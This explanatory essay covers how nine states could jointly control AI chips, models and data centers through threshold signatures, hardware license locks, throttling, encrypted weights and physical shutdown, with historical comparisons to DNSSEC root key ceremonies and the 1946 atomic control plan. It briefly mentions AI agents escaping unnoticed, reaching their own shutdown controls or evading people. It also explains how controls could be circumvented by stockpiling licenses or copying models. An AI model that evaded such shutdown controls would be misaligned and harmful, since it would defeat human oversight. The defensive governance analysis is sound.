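Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each state picks its own random secret and deals shares of it to every state, including itself. Each state then adds up the shares it has received, and the total is its share of a joint key. This key is the sum of all the secrets, but nobody ever computes it.

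In a small version, any two of three states can sign. All numbers are modulo 17, and the secrets are 4, 9 and 6.

| | Line | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealt by A | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Dealt by B | 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Dealt by C | 6 + x | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 2 + 9x | 11 | 3 | 12 |

The joint key is 2, because 4 + 9 + 6 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. A and B could recover it by combining their totals (2 × 11 − 3 = 19), but neither can alone. B, for instance, knows only one point on A's line and one on C's.

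A dishonest state could deal shares that don't lie on one curve, which would leave the others with a key that doesn't work. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the curve was 13 + 10x + 2x² and holder 5's share was 11. The dealer publishes 8 raised to the power of each coefficient, modulo 103, which gives 30, 93 and 64. Holder 5 computes 8¹¹, which is 23, and compares it with 30 × 93⁵ × 64²⁵, which is also 23. The two agree because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, so the product is 8 raised to the curve's value at x = 5. A false share of 12 would give 81 instead of 23 and fail the check.

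Anyone could work back from 30 to the secret 13 because these numbers are so small, but doing the same with numbers of a realistic size would take a quantum computer.

A state that receives a bad share can complain, and the others can either make the sender publish the disputed share or drop the sender's contribution. A state that sees the others' published values before choosing its own secret can influence the joint key. Protocols can prevent this by making every state commit to its choice beforehand. The details are easy to get wrong, and at least one published protocol for elections was insecure.

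### Guarding the internet's root key

A government would probably keep its share in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that uses a secret without revealing it in normal operation. If the module holds the only copy, a fire could destroy the share, but every backup gives a thief another target.

The best-documented example of guarding a key this way comes from the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, uses signatures to let resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, detect forged answers. Resolvers store the public half of a single root key and start their checks from it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the private half through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers.

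The operator keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has two modules, one of them a spare, and if both fail, the other site has duplicates, as a speaker explained in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

Volunteers from outside the operator fill two roles. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, and three of them must be present to activate a module. Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of those shares unlock the backups. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers in 13 countries, with only one in the United States. It excludes people affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Verisign is the American company that maintains the root zone, the top-level directory that the key protects.

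The officers meet at ceremonies roughly every quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the attendees as ICANN and Verisign staff, community representatives, external auditors and occasionally guests. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. Each officer's metal key opens a safe deposit box containing a smart card. Three cards activate the module, which signs the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter.

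The root key stays whole inside the module, so this is not a threshold signature. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. This is similar to the zeros that Blair said were on the Minuteman locks, but the card PIN was never meant to be secret. The safes, the cards and the witnesses protect the key.

But the safes are in the operator's buildings. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes, on camera, if the officers cannot attend and the existing signatures are about to expire. If neither site is usable, staff can generate a temporary key elsewhere. The officers can therefore witness misconduct and make it embarrassing, but they cannot physically prevent it.

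That makes sense for the internet, where a missed ceremony could make resolvers reject genuine addresses. But the nine states need to be able to stop the director by refusing to sign. If the treaty let him go ahead whenever key holders were "unavailable", he could describe four governments that refused to sign as unavailable.

The root key shows that people can run something like a renewable license for years. IANA's policy normally limits each signature to 21 days, so the operator needs a steady supply. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA added a rule that lets it sign further ahead in an emergency and hold the extra signatures until they are due. A caretaker could hold advance licenses for the nine states in much the same way.

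### One lost key in the cryptologists' election

A 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society of cryptographers, shows the risk of a quorum with no spare members. IACR was electing three directors and four officers through Helios, an online voting system. The members of its election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, were also the trustees, and each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the result.

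All three had to take part so that no two could read individual votes or learn the result on their own. Yung then irretrievably lost his private key, in what the association called an honest mistake. The association could no longer obtain or verify the result and had to cancel the election. heise online's *WTF* comments that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

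Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association appointed Michel Abdalla, its president, to replace him for the rerun. It also announced that two of the three keys would be enough to decrypt the results in future, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results*. The journalist Graham Turner says it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. With a two-of-three threshold, one trustee can lose a key without ruining the election, but any two can now decrypt votes together.

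The association could ask its members to vote again. The nine states might not recover so easily if they required all nine shares, because one ministry that carelessly lost its share could permanently block every renewal or stop order.

A lost share is also harder to notice if its holder needs it only for a stop order. States regularly test their renewal shares by using them, but a state might not look at its stop-order share for years. The root key's recovery shares have this problem too. Their holders must prove each year that they still have them, and every five years they travel to a site to test or update their cards, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The nine states could hold similar drills, preferably with a test message that the machines would not accept as a real order.

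### Replacing the shares but not the key

A thief could steal shares from one ministry at a time over several years until he had six. Proactive secret sharing counters this by replacing every share at regular intervals without changing the key. The thief then has to steal six shares within a single interval.

To replace the shares, each state deals shares of zero, and every state adds what it receives to its existing share. In the three-state example, suppose the lines the states deal add up to 3x. A, B and C add 3, 6 and 9, so their shares change from 11, 3 and 12 to 14, 9 and 4. The new shares lie on the line 2 + 12x, so the key is still 2. A thief who combined A's old share with B's new one would get the wrong key, 2 × 11 − 9 = 13.

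However, A's and B's old shares, 11 and 3, still give 2. Old shares can be used together for as long as the key remains usable, so the states must destroy them, including backups, after every replacement. Under a six-of-nine threshold, at least four states must do this so that no more than five old shares survive. The states cannot directly verify each other's deletions, but modules that overwrite old shares automatically would help if the states trusted the modules.

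Six shares determine the whole curve, so any six states can recompute a share that another state has lost. They can do this without revealing their own shares. They should replace lost shares before three are missing, because a fourth loss would leave too few to recover any of them.

Changing the key itself is much slower, because every machine needs the new public key. The states would have to do it if they suspected that someone had stolen six shares, or if they moved to quantum-resistant signatures.

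Replacing the root key is taking almost three years. The operator generated the present key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Many resolvers automatically accept a new key that has appeared with the old key's signature for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the present key, according to ICANN. The present key began signing on October 11, 2026. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for January 11, 2027 and its removal for March 22.

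On October 15, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, relayed this in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption but described a few failures. One administrator reported that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains and that email was stuck. A router owner said that his firmware had only the old key.

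This was only the second change since 2010, although IANA aims for one every three years. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the operator abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the manufacturer's support for the modules would have ended while the key was still in use.

Some owners of AI chips would want to miss the key change, a problem that resolvers mostly don't have. If a chip ran until it received a stop order, its owner might deliberately keep the old key so that the chip would reject every order signed with the new one. Owners would have a good reason to install the new key if their chips needed licenses to run.

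### Who may reissue the shares

Proactive sharing can also give the shares to a different set of holders. Six existing holders each split their share among the new group, and each new holder combines the pieces it receives into a new share. The public key doesn't change, so the machines don't need an update.

The ability to reissue shares is dangerous under a six-of-nine threshold, because any six states can reissue them to whomever they like and set any threshold. They could drop the other three states and adopt a four-of-six rule for themselves. The treaty could require eight votes for this, but the authority's machines would still accept signatures from shares that only six states had agreed to reissue. The states could program their modules to refuse to reissue shares without eight approvals, but enforcement would then depend on those modules. With a signature list, the authority's machines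 could themselves require eight signatures before accepting a new list of members.

Each state should choose who holds its key share, and the director should have no part in the decision. The root key's operator chooses its own outside representatives. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it can dismiss an officer who fails to attend a ceremony in a year and retire one who has served for more than five years. It replaces at most one officer per regular ceremony for long service, which limits how fast it could appoint allies. But a director with similar powers could gradually replace the officials who are supposed to restrain him.

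Removing or adding a state also changes how many states can block the license:

| Members | Needed to renew | Needed to stop by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose soldiers overthrow State F's government in a coup and seize its vault. If F has split its share among three national bodies, the soldiers need the pieces held by two of them, which may take a few days to get. The other states could use that time to reissue the shares without F. But six governments could also exclude F after an election they disliked by calling it a coup. An independent court could review the decision, and the treaty could limit any suspension to a few months. Whatever the court ruled, F would get a share back only if six states took part in issuing it.

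**Rival governments.** If F's government is overthrown, its deposed ministers might escape with a backup of the key share. The two copies would still count only once, but either government could sign with its own. F's signature would be missing only if both refused, so F would be more likely to sign and less able to block. In 1971 the United Nations recognized Beijing instead of Taipei as China's representative. If the seat had come with a key share, Taipei would still have had the share after losing the seat. The other key holders would have to choose between the claimants when they next reissued the shares. If a director made the choice, he could pick whichever government would sign for him.

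If State A annexes State B and takes its share, A needs two allies instead of three to block a license. The other states can cancel B's share by reissuing their own, or give a new share to a government in exile. But A and its two allies would control four of the nine shares, so they could also block the reissue. The treaty could deny A a vote on the reissue, but the remaining states would still have only five of the six shares needed.

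**Withdrawal.** When State C leaves the treaty, it can return its smart card but keep a copy of its key share. The treaty could make C's formal notice trigger a reissue without C, so that nobody has to decide whether to order one. Six of the remaining eight states must still carry out the reissue. If four states left together and refused to help, the other five could neither produce a joint signature nor issue new shares.

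**Admission.** A tenth state's share is one more point on the same curve. Any six members can compute it without telling the other three, and nobody else's share changes. If the threshold stays at six, stopping the machines then takes five refusals instead of four. Six governments that supported the director could therefore protect him by admitting states friendly to him, possibly in secret. A signature list would at least expose this, because the machines could not count a new member's signature until someone added its public key to the list.

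## How a signature stops chips, models and data centers

The nine states' joint signature could take effect at several points, from the circuits on a chip to a building's power supply. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts shutdowns by the level at which they act, from hardware and buildings to software and communications. At each level, an "intervention owner" has the technical control to carry out an order. This owner may not be the company that developed the AI.

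An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. It can block one network address or cut the connections among many, and it can disconnect one chip in a data center or the whole site. Broader interventions tend to cause more collateral damage.

The states' signature bypasses the owner of a switch only where the machine itself checks it. For the nine states' machines, the levels would compare roughly as follows:

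| Level | What checks for the states' consent | When it takes effect | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | circuits on the chip | when the chip has used up its license | other chips | issue a new license |
| Firmware | the chip's built-in software | when the license expires | possibly the same chip, very slowly | issue a new license |
| Stored model | the device that decrypts the model | the next time someone tries to load it | copies already running | release the key shares, if enough still exist |
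| Running model | the software that serves it | almost at once | other models on the same machines | restore access |
| Network | a controller or the site's staff | almost at once | the chips, cut off from outside | reconnect |
| Power | a controller or the site's staff | almost at once, unless backup power takes over | other sites | restore power and reload the models |

Feldgoise and colleagues also list what officials must work out before they give an order: where the incident comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, and how to check that it worked. Blocking an address might be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may take several broad measures at once. Collecting six signatures doesn't resolve any of these questions, so the nine states would need to agree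 beforehand on which switch each kind of order operates.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works like this:

1. The block generates a fresh random number, or nonce. Unlike the nonces in FROST, this one is not secret.
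2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs each nonce with a secret key. The result is a license for that block.
4. The block checks the license against a public key built into its circuitry. If the license is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter called the usage allowance.
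5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The fresh nonce prevents an owner from using the same license twice. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block takes two licenses a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licenses, although he gives a figure ten times as high. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about one in 10²⁶.

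A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. Someone tampering with a chip would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the rest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that 40,000 transistors may be too few once a block includes protection against such attacks.

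The allowance measures use rather than time. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once, but a license would last longer on an idle chip. A director who expected the states to refuse new licenses could collect them in advance, leave some chips idle and run those chips after everyone thought the machines had stopped. He would have to keep them switched on, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts. The states could also limit this stockpiling by making each license small.

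Selective enforcement has a different problem, because a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. If the states cut off one company, another could submit that company's nonces as its own. The authorizer could limit each customer to the number of nonces that its registered chips should produce, so that a company submitting another's nonces would have to give up some of its own computing. Petrie also suggests blocks that build the nonce from their own identity and a counter, in case random number generators prove unreliable. These blocks would solve this problem too.

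### From one authorizer to six governments

Petrie leaves open who the authorizer should be. To protect against theft of the key, he suggests a quorum of independent parties, for example through a multisignature, and he mentions approval by several parties as future work. He does not design a threshold signature, so using one would extend his proposal.

The extension would change little on the chip, because each block would still check one signature against one public key. Six states would produce that signature jointly. They could not use FROST directly, because Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures, which FROST does not produce. The designers could change the circuit that checks signatures, or the states could use a more complicated threshold protocol that produces ECDSA signatures.

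The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. This makes a threshold signature, whose shares and holders can change, a better choice than a list of nine separate keys. With a list, a thief who stole a state's signing key could use it for the rest of the chip's life, and a tenth state could never join. But if the states lost four of the nine shares of a threshold key, every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out.

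Petrie's million chips would also need two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, and six governments could hardly exchange two rounds of messages for each. The governments could instead sign a short summary of a large batch of nonces. Each block would then check the signature and confirm that its own nonce was in the batch, which would take extra circuitry.

Petrie also recommends some blocks that rely on a secret shared by the chip and the authorizer, in case someone breaks the public-key method. A threshold signature would not control those blocks. A single official who held these secrets could refuse to use them and so stop the chips, so the states would have to divide the secrets as well.

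A single, more powerful lock would be easier to adapt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security processor between the AI chip and the outside world, and suggests that it could require a license signed by all or a majority of a set of governments. A general-purpose processor could count six separate signatures or apply a regional rule without the tight limits of a tiny circuit. However, Ansari points out that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.

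### Licenses in firmware, and slower chips

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie had earlier proposed putting a license check in firmware, using security hardware that chips already contain, as the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch. According to Ansari, the H100 already checks its firmware for a valid signature at startup. The states would lose control if someone able to sign firmware removed the license check.

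Ansari also describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Ten thousand expired chips would have about the computing power of a hundred licensed ones. That would stop most large training runs but might leave enough for essential services.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) examines ways to slow a chip without stopping it completely. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent, so the same work took up to five times as long. After a cut, the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Checking the signed order would probably account for most of the delay before the cut.

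Some of these restrictions mainly affect one stage of a model's work. Shrinking the chip's shared cache, which stores recently used data, made processing a prompt much slower but barely affected generating an answer. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation.

A throttled model can still produce the same answers, but more slowly, which gives investigators more time. An operator who wants to keep the original speed must switch to a weaker model. Throttling could be a useful first response to ambiguous evidence for the nine states, because throttling a model by mistake would do less harm than stopping it completely.

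### Stored weights and running models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines, so the states might want joint control of the stored weights as well as the chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a device to encrypt weights before they leave it, possibly so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. This controls where the model can run, but doesn't divide the decryption key among governments. Under split custody, the device would also divide the key into nine Shamir shares, send one to each state and erase the key. To load the model again, a device would need shares from six states. It would rebuild the key internally, decrypt the weights into its memory and erase the key again.

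This protects stored copies, including stolen ones, but it doesn't stop a running model. In practice, a chip needs decrypted weights to run a large model at a useful speed, and once they are in memory, the model can continue without any state's share. The states can prevent new copies from starting, but they need another way to stop one that is already running.

Cutting the power would work well with split custody. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so if the only remaining copies of the model are encrypted, it cannot restart unless six states cooperate. This would fail if the director had saved an unencrypted copy, so the device would have to prevent unencrypted weights from leaving.

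States can later release shares they have withheld, but they may be unable to recover shares they have deleted. If four states destroyed their shares and all backups, the other five could never recover that encrypted copy. The states might want this when they dissolve the authority, but four allies of a violator could also do it to destroy a model that was about to expose the violation.

The simplest switch for a model that is already running is in the software that serves it to users. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that disconnecting users from a data center, or shutting it down, works well for models hosted there. Models on local devices are harder to stop because a shutdown order must reach the device and the owner may have disabled the switch. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that you would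 have to find every copy first.

A software switch is also weakest when the model itself is the problem. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI agent with broad access to a computer may be able to reach the controls on that computer. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The nine states would therefore want the signature check to run where the authority's models could not alter it.

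### Cutting the power or the network

If all the chips are in monitored facilities, the last resort is to cut their power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can do this for every chip in a facility from a single point. They expect it to work even when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

An ordinary circuit breaker cannot check a signature. Engineers could connect it to a controller that cuts the power when the states' license lapses, or staff could cut the power when they receive a signed order. Either way, the data center's backup batteries and generators would also have to be cut off. A government could also send its own officials to a site on its territory.

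Cutting the network is less drastic, but it leaves the chips running. A model could keep working on data already stored at the site, though it could no longer attack outside computers through that connection. Chips with license checks would stop when their current licenses ran out, because new ones could not reach them over the network. Petrie suggests delivering licenses by satellite link or hand-carried storage device in an emergency, so the states would have to control those routes too.

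### What exists and what needs new chips

Cloud companies can already cut off customers, and inspectors can already visit data centers. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and puts both in the most ready category. Hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development, which on Ansari's scale means they are plausible but have no working prototype.

Joint control is further from use. Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and nobody has built a prototype. Designers still have to work out how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories and how much delay the signatures add.

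Other assessments are somewhat more optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of chips that run only workloads signed by a verifier as medium, with a timeline of two to five years, but warns that the verifier might need substantial access to developers' algorithms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that credible ways to restrict computing already exist, but concede that some that involve hardware changes are not ready to deploy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list tamper resistance, cost and lead time among the open problems.

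Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in enforcement would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread enough. If serious work had begun when the survey appeared in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments have a practical way to require locks today because only a few companies can make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this concentration may weaken over a similar period.

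Millions of chips are already in use without such a lock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the facilities housing only about 15 percent of the total, although its search was limited to large sites.

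A signature cannot stop an unlocked chip directly. If the states know where the chip is, they can control its power, network and building. They must first find a hidden chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites may miss data centers below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

The authority's own machines would be easier to control, because the states would know where they were and could specify what went into them. The states could start with existing chips in guarded buildings, combine firmware licenses with a power controller, and install chips with security blocks once manufacturers made them. Extending this control to every company's chips would take much longer.

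### When hospitals and power grids depend on the same machines

Ma and Forzani criticize full-chip shutdown because it stops all the work on a chip, including harmless work that has nothing to do with AI. If a hospital's scan-reading software shared chips with a forbidden training run, both would stop when the chips' license lapsed.

The damage could spread beyond the chip's owner. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, which makes an abrupt shutdown riskier. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while large companies can afford a wider range.

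Under Petrie's design, every chip would restart after a blackout with an allowance of zero and need a new license before it could work. If a grid operator used those chips to plan the recovery, it would need licenses to do so, but the network that delivers them might also be without power. Grid operators would need an emergency way to receive licenses or a reserve of chips that don't require them.

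The states could protect essential services by approving specific models rather than the chips that run them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as safe. Chips would then run that model even without an operating license, so a hospital could keep using its approved scan reader on chips that would not train anything new. But the approval would be irrevocable, and people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. If any one state could grant such approvals, it could also exempt its own projects.

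Petrie recommends different authorization keys for different batches of chips, to limit the harm from a theft. The states could use the same arrangement to give hospital chips longer licenses than research chips. They would still have to inspect how owners used the chips, because a company could avoid the shorter licenses by buying from the hospital batch.

The director would have a reason to make a shutdown more harmful. If he offered hospitals cheap computing on the authority's own machines, the states could no longer stop him without harming patients. The treaty could forbid the authority to use those machines for anything except enforcement, and inspectors could check for other uses before each renewal.

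## Data centers spread across member states as a physical veto

A government can stop a data center on its own territory without any key, by cutting the power, sending in police, or taking the machines away. If the authority's data centers were spread across several member states, each host could shut down part of the enforcement system this way, even if the director's engineers had removed the signature check from every machine.

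### The strategic balance of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed something similar for atomic energy. It was the work of American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States had its plants at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, so other nations could only trust its peaceful intentions or start secret programs of their own. The authority would therefore build similar plants in other countries.

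The group did not think the authority could defend a plant against the country hosting it. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be "little more than a token". The group relied instead on other countries having similar plants and stockpiles on their own soil, so that a seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". It wanted the charter to establish this strategic balance, partly in case the authority or the United Nations collapsed.

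For protection, the group wanted not only distribution but also small stockpiles, plants designed to be hard to misuse, and material "denatured" so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Under those conditions, they estimated, a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect a war. Other countries would notice the seizure at once and could use that time to prepare.

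*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts how one member of the group imagined this. In his scenario, the ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the international staff, then sets his scientists to work on a bomb. The other members ask what has happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, was less confident and thought the warning might be as short as three months.

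The plants would also produce useful heat and electricity, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the best places for power might not give the best strategic balance. It proposed choosing the host countries on security grounds and letting each host choose the site within its borders. A host that thought it might later seize its plant could have picked a site next to an army base.

The balance would also have come late. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that their country's plants would stay in place during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the United States "in a favorable position". An AI authority that began in existing data centers would give the same advantage to the states that already had the most.

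### The Soviet objections

The revised plan that Baruch presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946 added punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The commission adopted a report containing this provision on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

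The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that international ownership and management would lead to interference in a country's internal affairs. His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky later argued that the Soviet Union would have to reveal the locations of its heavy industry and arms factories, and that UN inspectors would pass this map of military targets to American commanders. Vyshinsky preferred national quotas of raw materials and atomic fuel. The commission had tried to address part of this concern in its second report. According to Wu, it wanted the treaty to set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, because the question affected world security too much for the agency to decide.

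Soviet delegates expected the United States to command a dependable voting majority in the agency proposed under the Baruch Plan. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko called the plan "a sort of international trust" under American control. He wanted a convention banning atomic weapons to come first, with all existing ones destroyed within three months and inspection as a supplement to the ban.

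Gromyko refused to weaken the veto, the rule that the Security Council's permanent members must agree on matters of peace and security. The United States had itself insisted on that rule a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency take some decisions on inspection by majority vote. Wu suggests that the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not exploring the offer.

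The negotiations stopped in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test. The authority never existed, so nobody knows whether balancing its plants across countries would have deterred a seizure.

A country that hosted a plant could have sent soldiers to seize it, and Baruch could not have removed that veto by changing the voting rules. But the veto would have covered only the plant on the country's own soil. It would not have protected the Soviet Union from a majority that voted to punish it, or stopped plants in countries friendly to Washington from operating. A member state that distrusted the AI authority would be in much the same position.

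### When one host can stop the work

A host government's power to stop a job depends on how the job uses the sites. If it needs every site, any one host can end it by closing its own. If the authority keeps a complete working copy of a model at each of r sites, the model keeps running until all r hosts act. With copies in A, B and C, for example, governments A and B could close their sites and the model would still run in C. One friendly host government could therefore protect the director from all the others, much as it could if the machines accepted a license from any single state.

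The director would normally decide how many copies to make, and he would have a good reason to make several, since fires and power failures happen. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection, so a government that debated a shutdown in public would give him plenty of time to send the model elsewhere. The 1946 group didn't have this problem, because a uranium plant can't be sent over a network.

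The states could in principle arrange the work so that any four of nine hosts could stop it and no three could. They would divide the system into essential parts, one for each possible group of four hosts, and run each part only at those four sites. Every part would still be running somewhere if three hosts closed their sites, but one part would stop if a fourth did the same. The system would need 126 parts, and each host would have to run 56 of them, the same numbers as for Shamir's padlocks. This would be a very impractical way to run a computer system, and the director could defeat the veto by copying the missing part to a fifth site.

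A six-of-nine license gives the states the same result as a physical veto with much less trouble, as long as the machines check the license. The physical veto is more useful as a backup in case the machines stop checking it.

### An example with half the computing in one state

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would put half of a joint project's computing in the United States. Suppose the nine states do something similar, with State A hosting half of the authority's capacity, B to F a tenth each, and G, H and I none. The table compares this with six equal sites.

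| | A hosts 50%, B to F host 10% each | Six equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts needed to remove at least 50% | A alone, or B, C, D, E and F together | any three |
| Hosts needed to remove at least 80% | A and any three of the others | any five |
| What the largest host keeps if it seizes its part | 50%, five times as much as any other host | about 17%, the same as any other host |
| Hosts needed to stop a job that fits at any site and has a copy at each | all six | all six |

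In the unequal arrangement, no group of states can remove 80% of the director's capacity without A. The other five can remove at most half, and only if they all take part, while A can remove half by itself in an afternoon if it turns against him.

A seizure by A would also upset the balance that the 1946 group wanted. Together, the other five hosts would have as much computing as A, but none would come close alone. If they closed their sites in protest, only A's computing would still be running. Under the equal arrangement, a host that seized its site would face five others with five times its computing combined.

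The authority could also keep operating after member states shut down most of its computing capacity. If checking chip records and issuing licenses takes 5% of its computing, the director could lose 90% and still cut off a company's chips. He would have to give up large training runs and perhaps some of his searches for violators. A partial shutdown might therefore weaken enforcement against a determined cheater more than it weakens the director's power over ordinary companies.

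G, H and I can sign or refuse to sign a license, but they host no data center that they could enter. If the signature check stopped working, they would depend entirely on the six hosts.

The hosts' shares of the computing could also change over time. If the director doubled only A's capacity, A would have two thirds of the total, and the other five hosts together could no longer remove half. The treaty should follow the UN commission's sensible approach by fixing each host's share and requiring the director to get the members' consent to change it.

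### Evidence on training and running models at distant sites

In everyday use, separate copies of a model can answer separate requests, so the sites don't need to exchange much data. The authority could run its models this way in every host state, and if it lost one site, it would lose only the copies there.

Training ties machines together more closely, because they must keep combining their results. In ordinary synchronous training they do this at every step, which requires very fast links. Companies have nevertheless begun to spread training across sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated fiber network would connect its new data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that one training job could use both. This is one company's account of sites in a single country. An authority would have to run such links across borders, and each host state could cut them.

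Other methods need less communication. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard and colleagues, 2025), groups of machines train separately for a while and exchange only part of the model at a time. The paper reported similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, for models with billions of parameters. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the company Prime Intellect used volunteers' computers around the world to help train a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The volunteers' computers mostly produced practice answers, which is easier to spread out than updating the model. Both projects were far smaller than the training of leading models.

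These results weaken the physical veto over training. If one site closes, the operator can usually resume from the last saved version at the others. If speed depends only on the number of machines left, losing B's tenth of the machines at the start would stretch a 90-day run to 100 days, and losing A's half would stretch it to 180. A host could stop the run for good only if the remaining sites were too small to finish in a useful time, or if that host held the only saved version.

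### Stopping a site and capturing it

A host state that can send police to turn off a data center could also have them seize it and keep it running. The host would then have the authority's chips, its records of every member's computing, and perhaps its models. The other states might not be able to tell for several days whether the host intended to shut the data center down or keep it running.

The 1946 group could rely on a delay of about a year between a seizure and the production of weapons. A seized data center could be dangerous much sooner. If the models were already loaded and the staff cooperated, the host state could put the models to a new use within hours. Even without them, it could start training its own.

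A seizure might also be harder to notice. Under the 1946 plan, soldiers at the gate would have been a clear warning. But a host could place a few of its own engineers on the data center's staff and copy the models over some months while the machines ran normally, so the other members would see nothing wrong.

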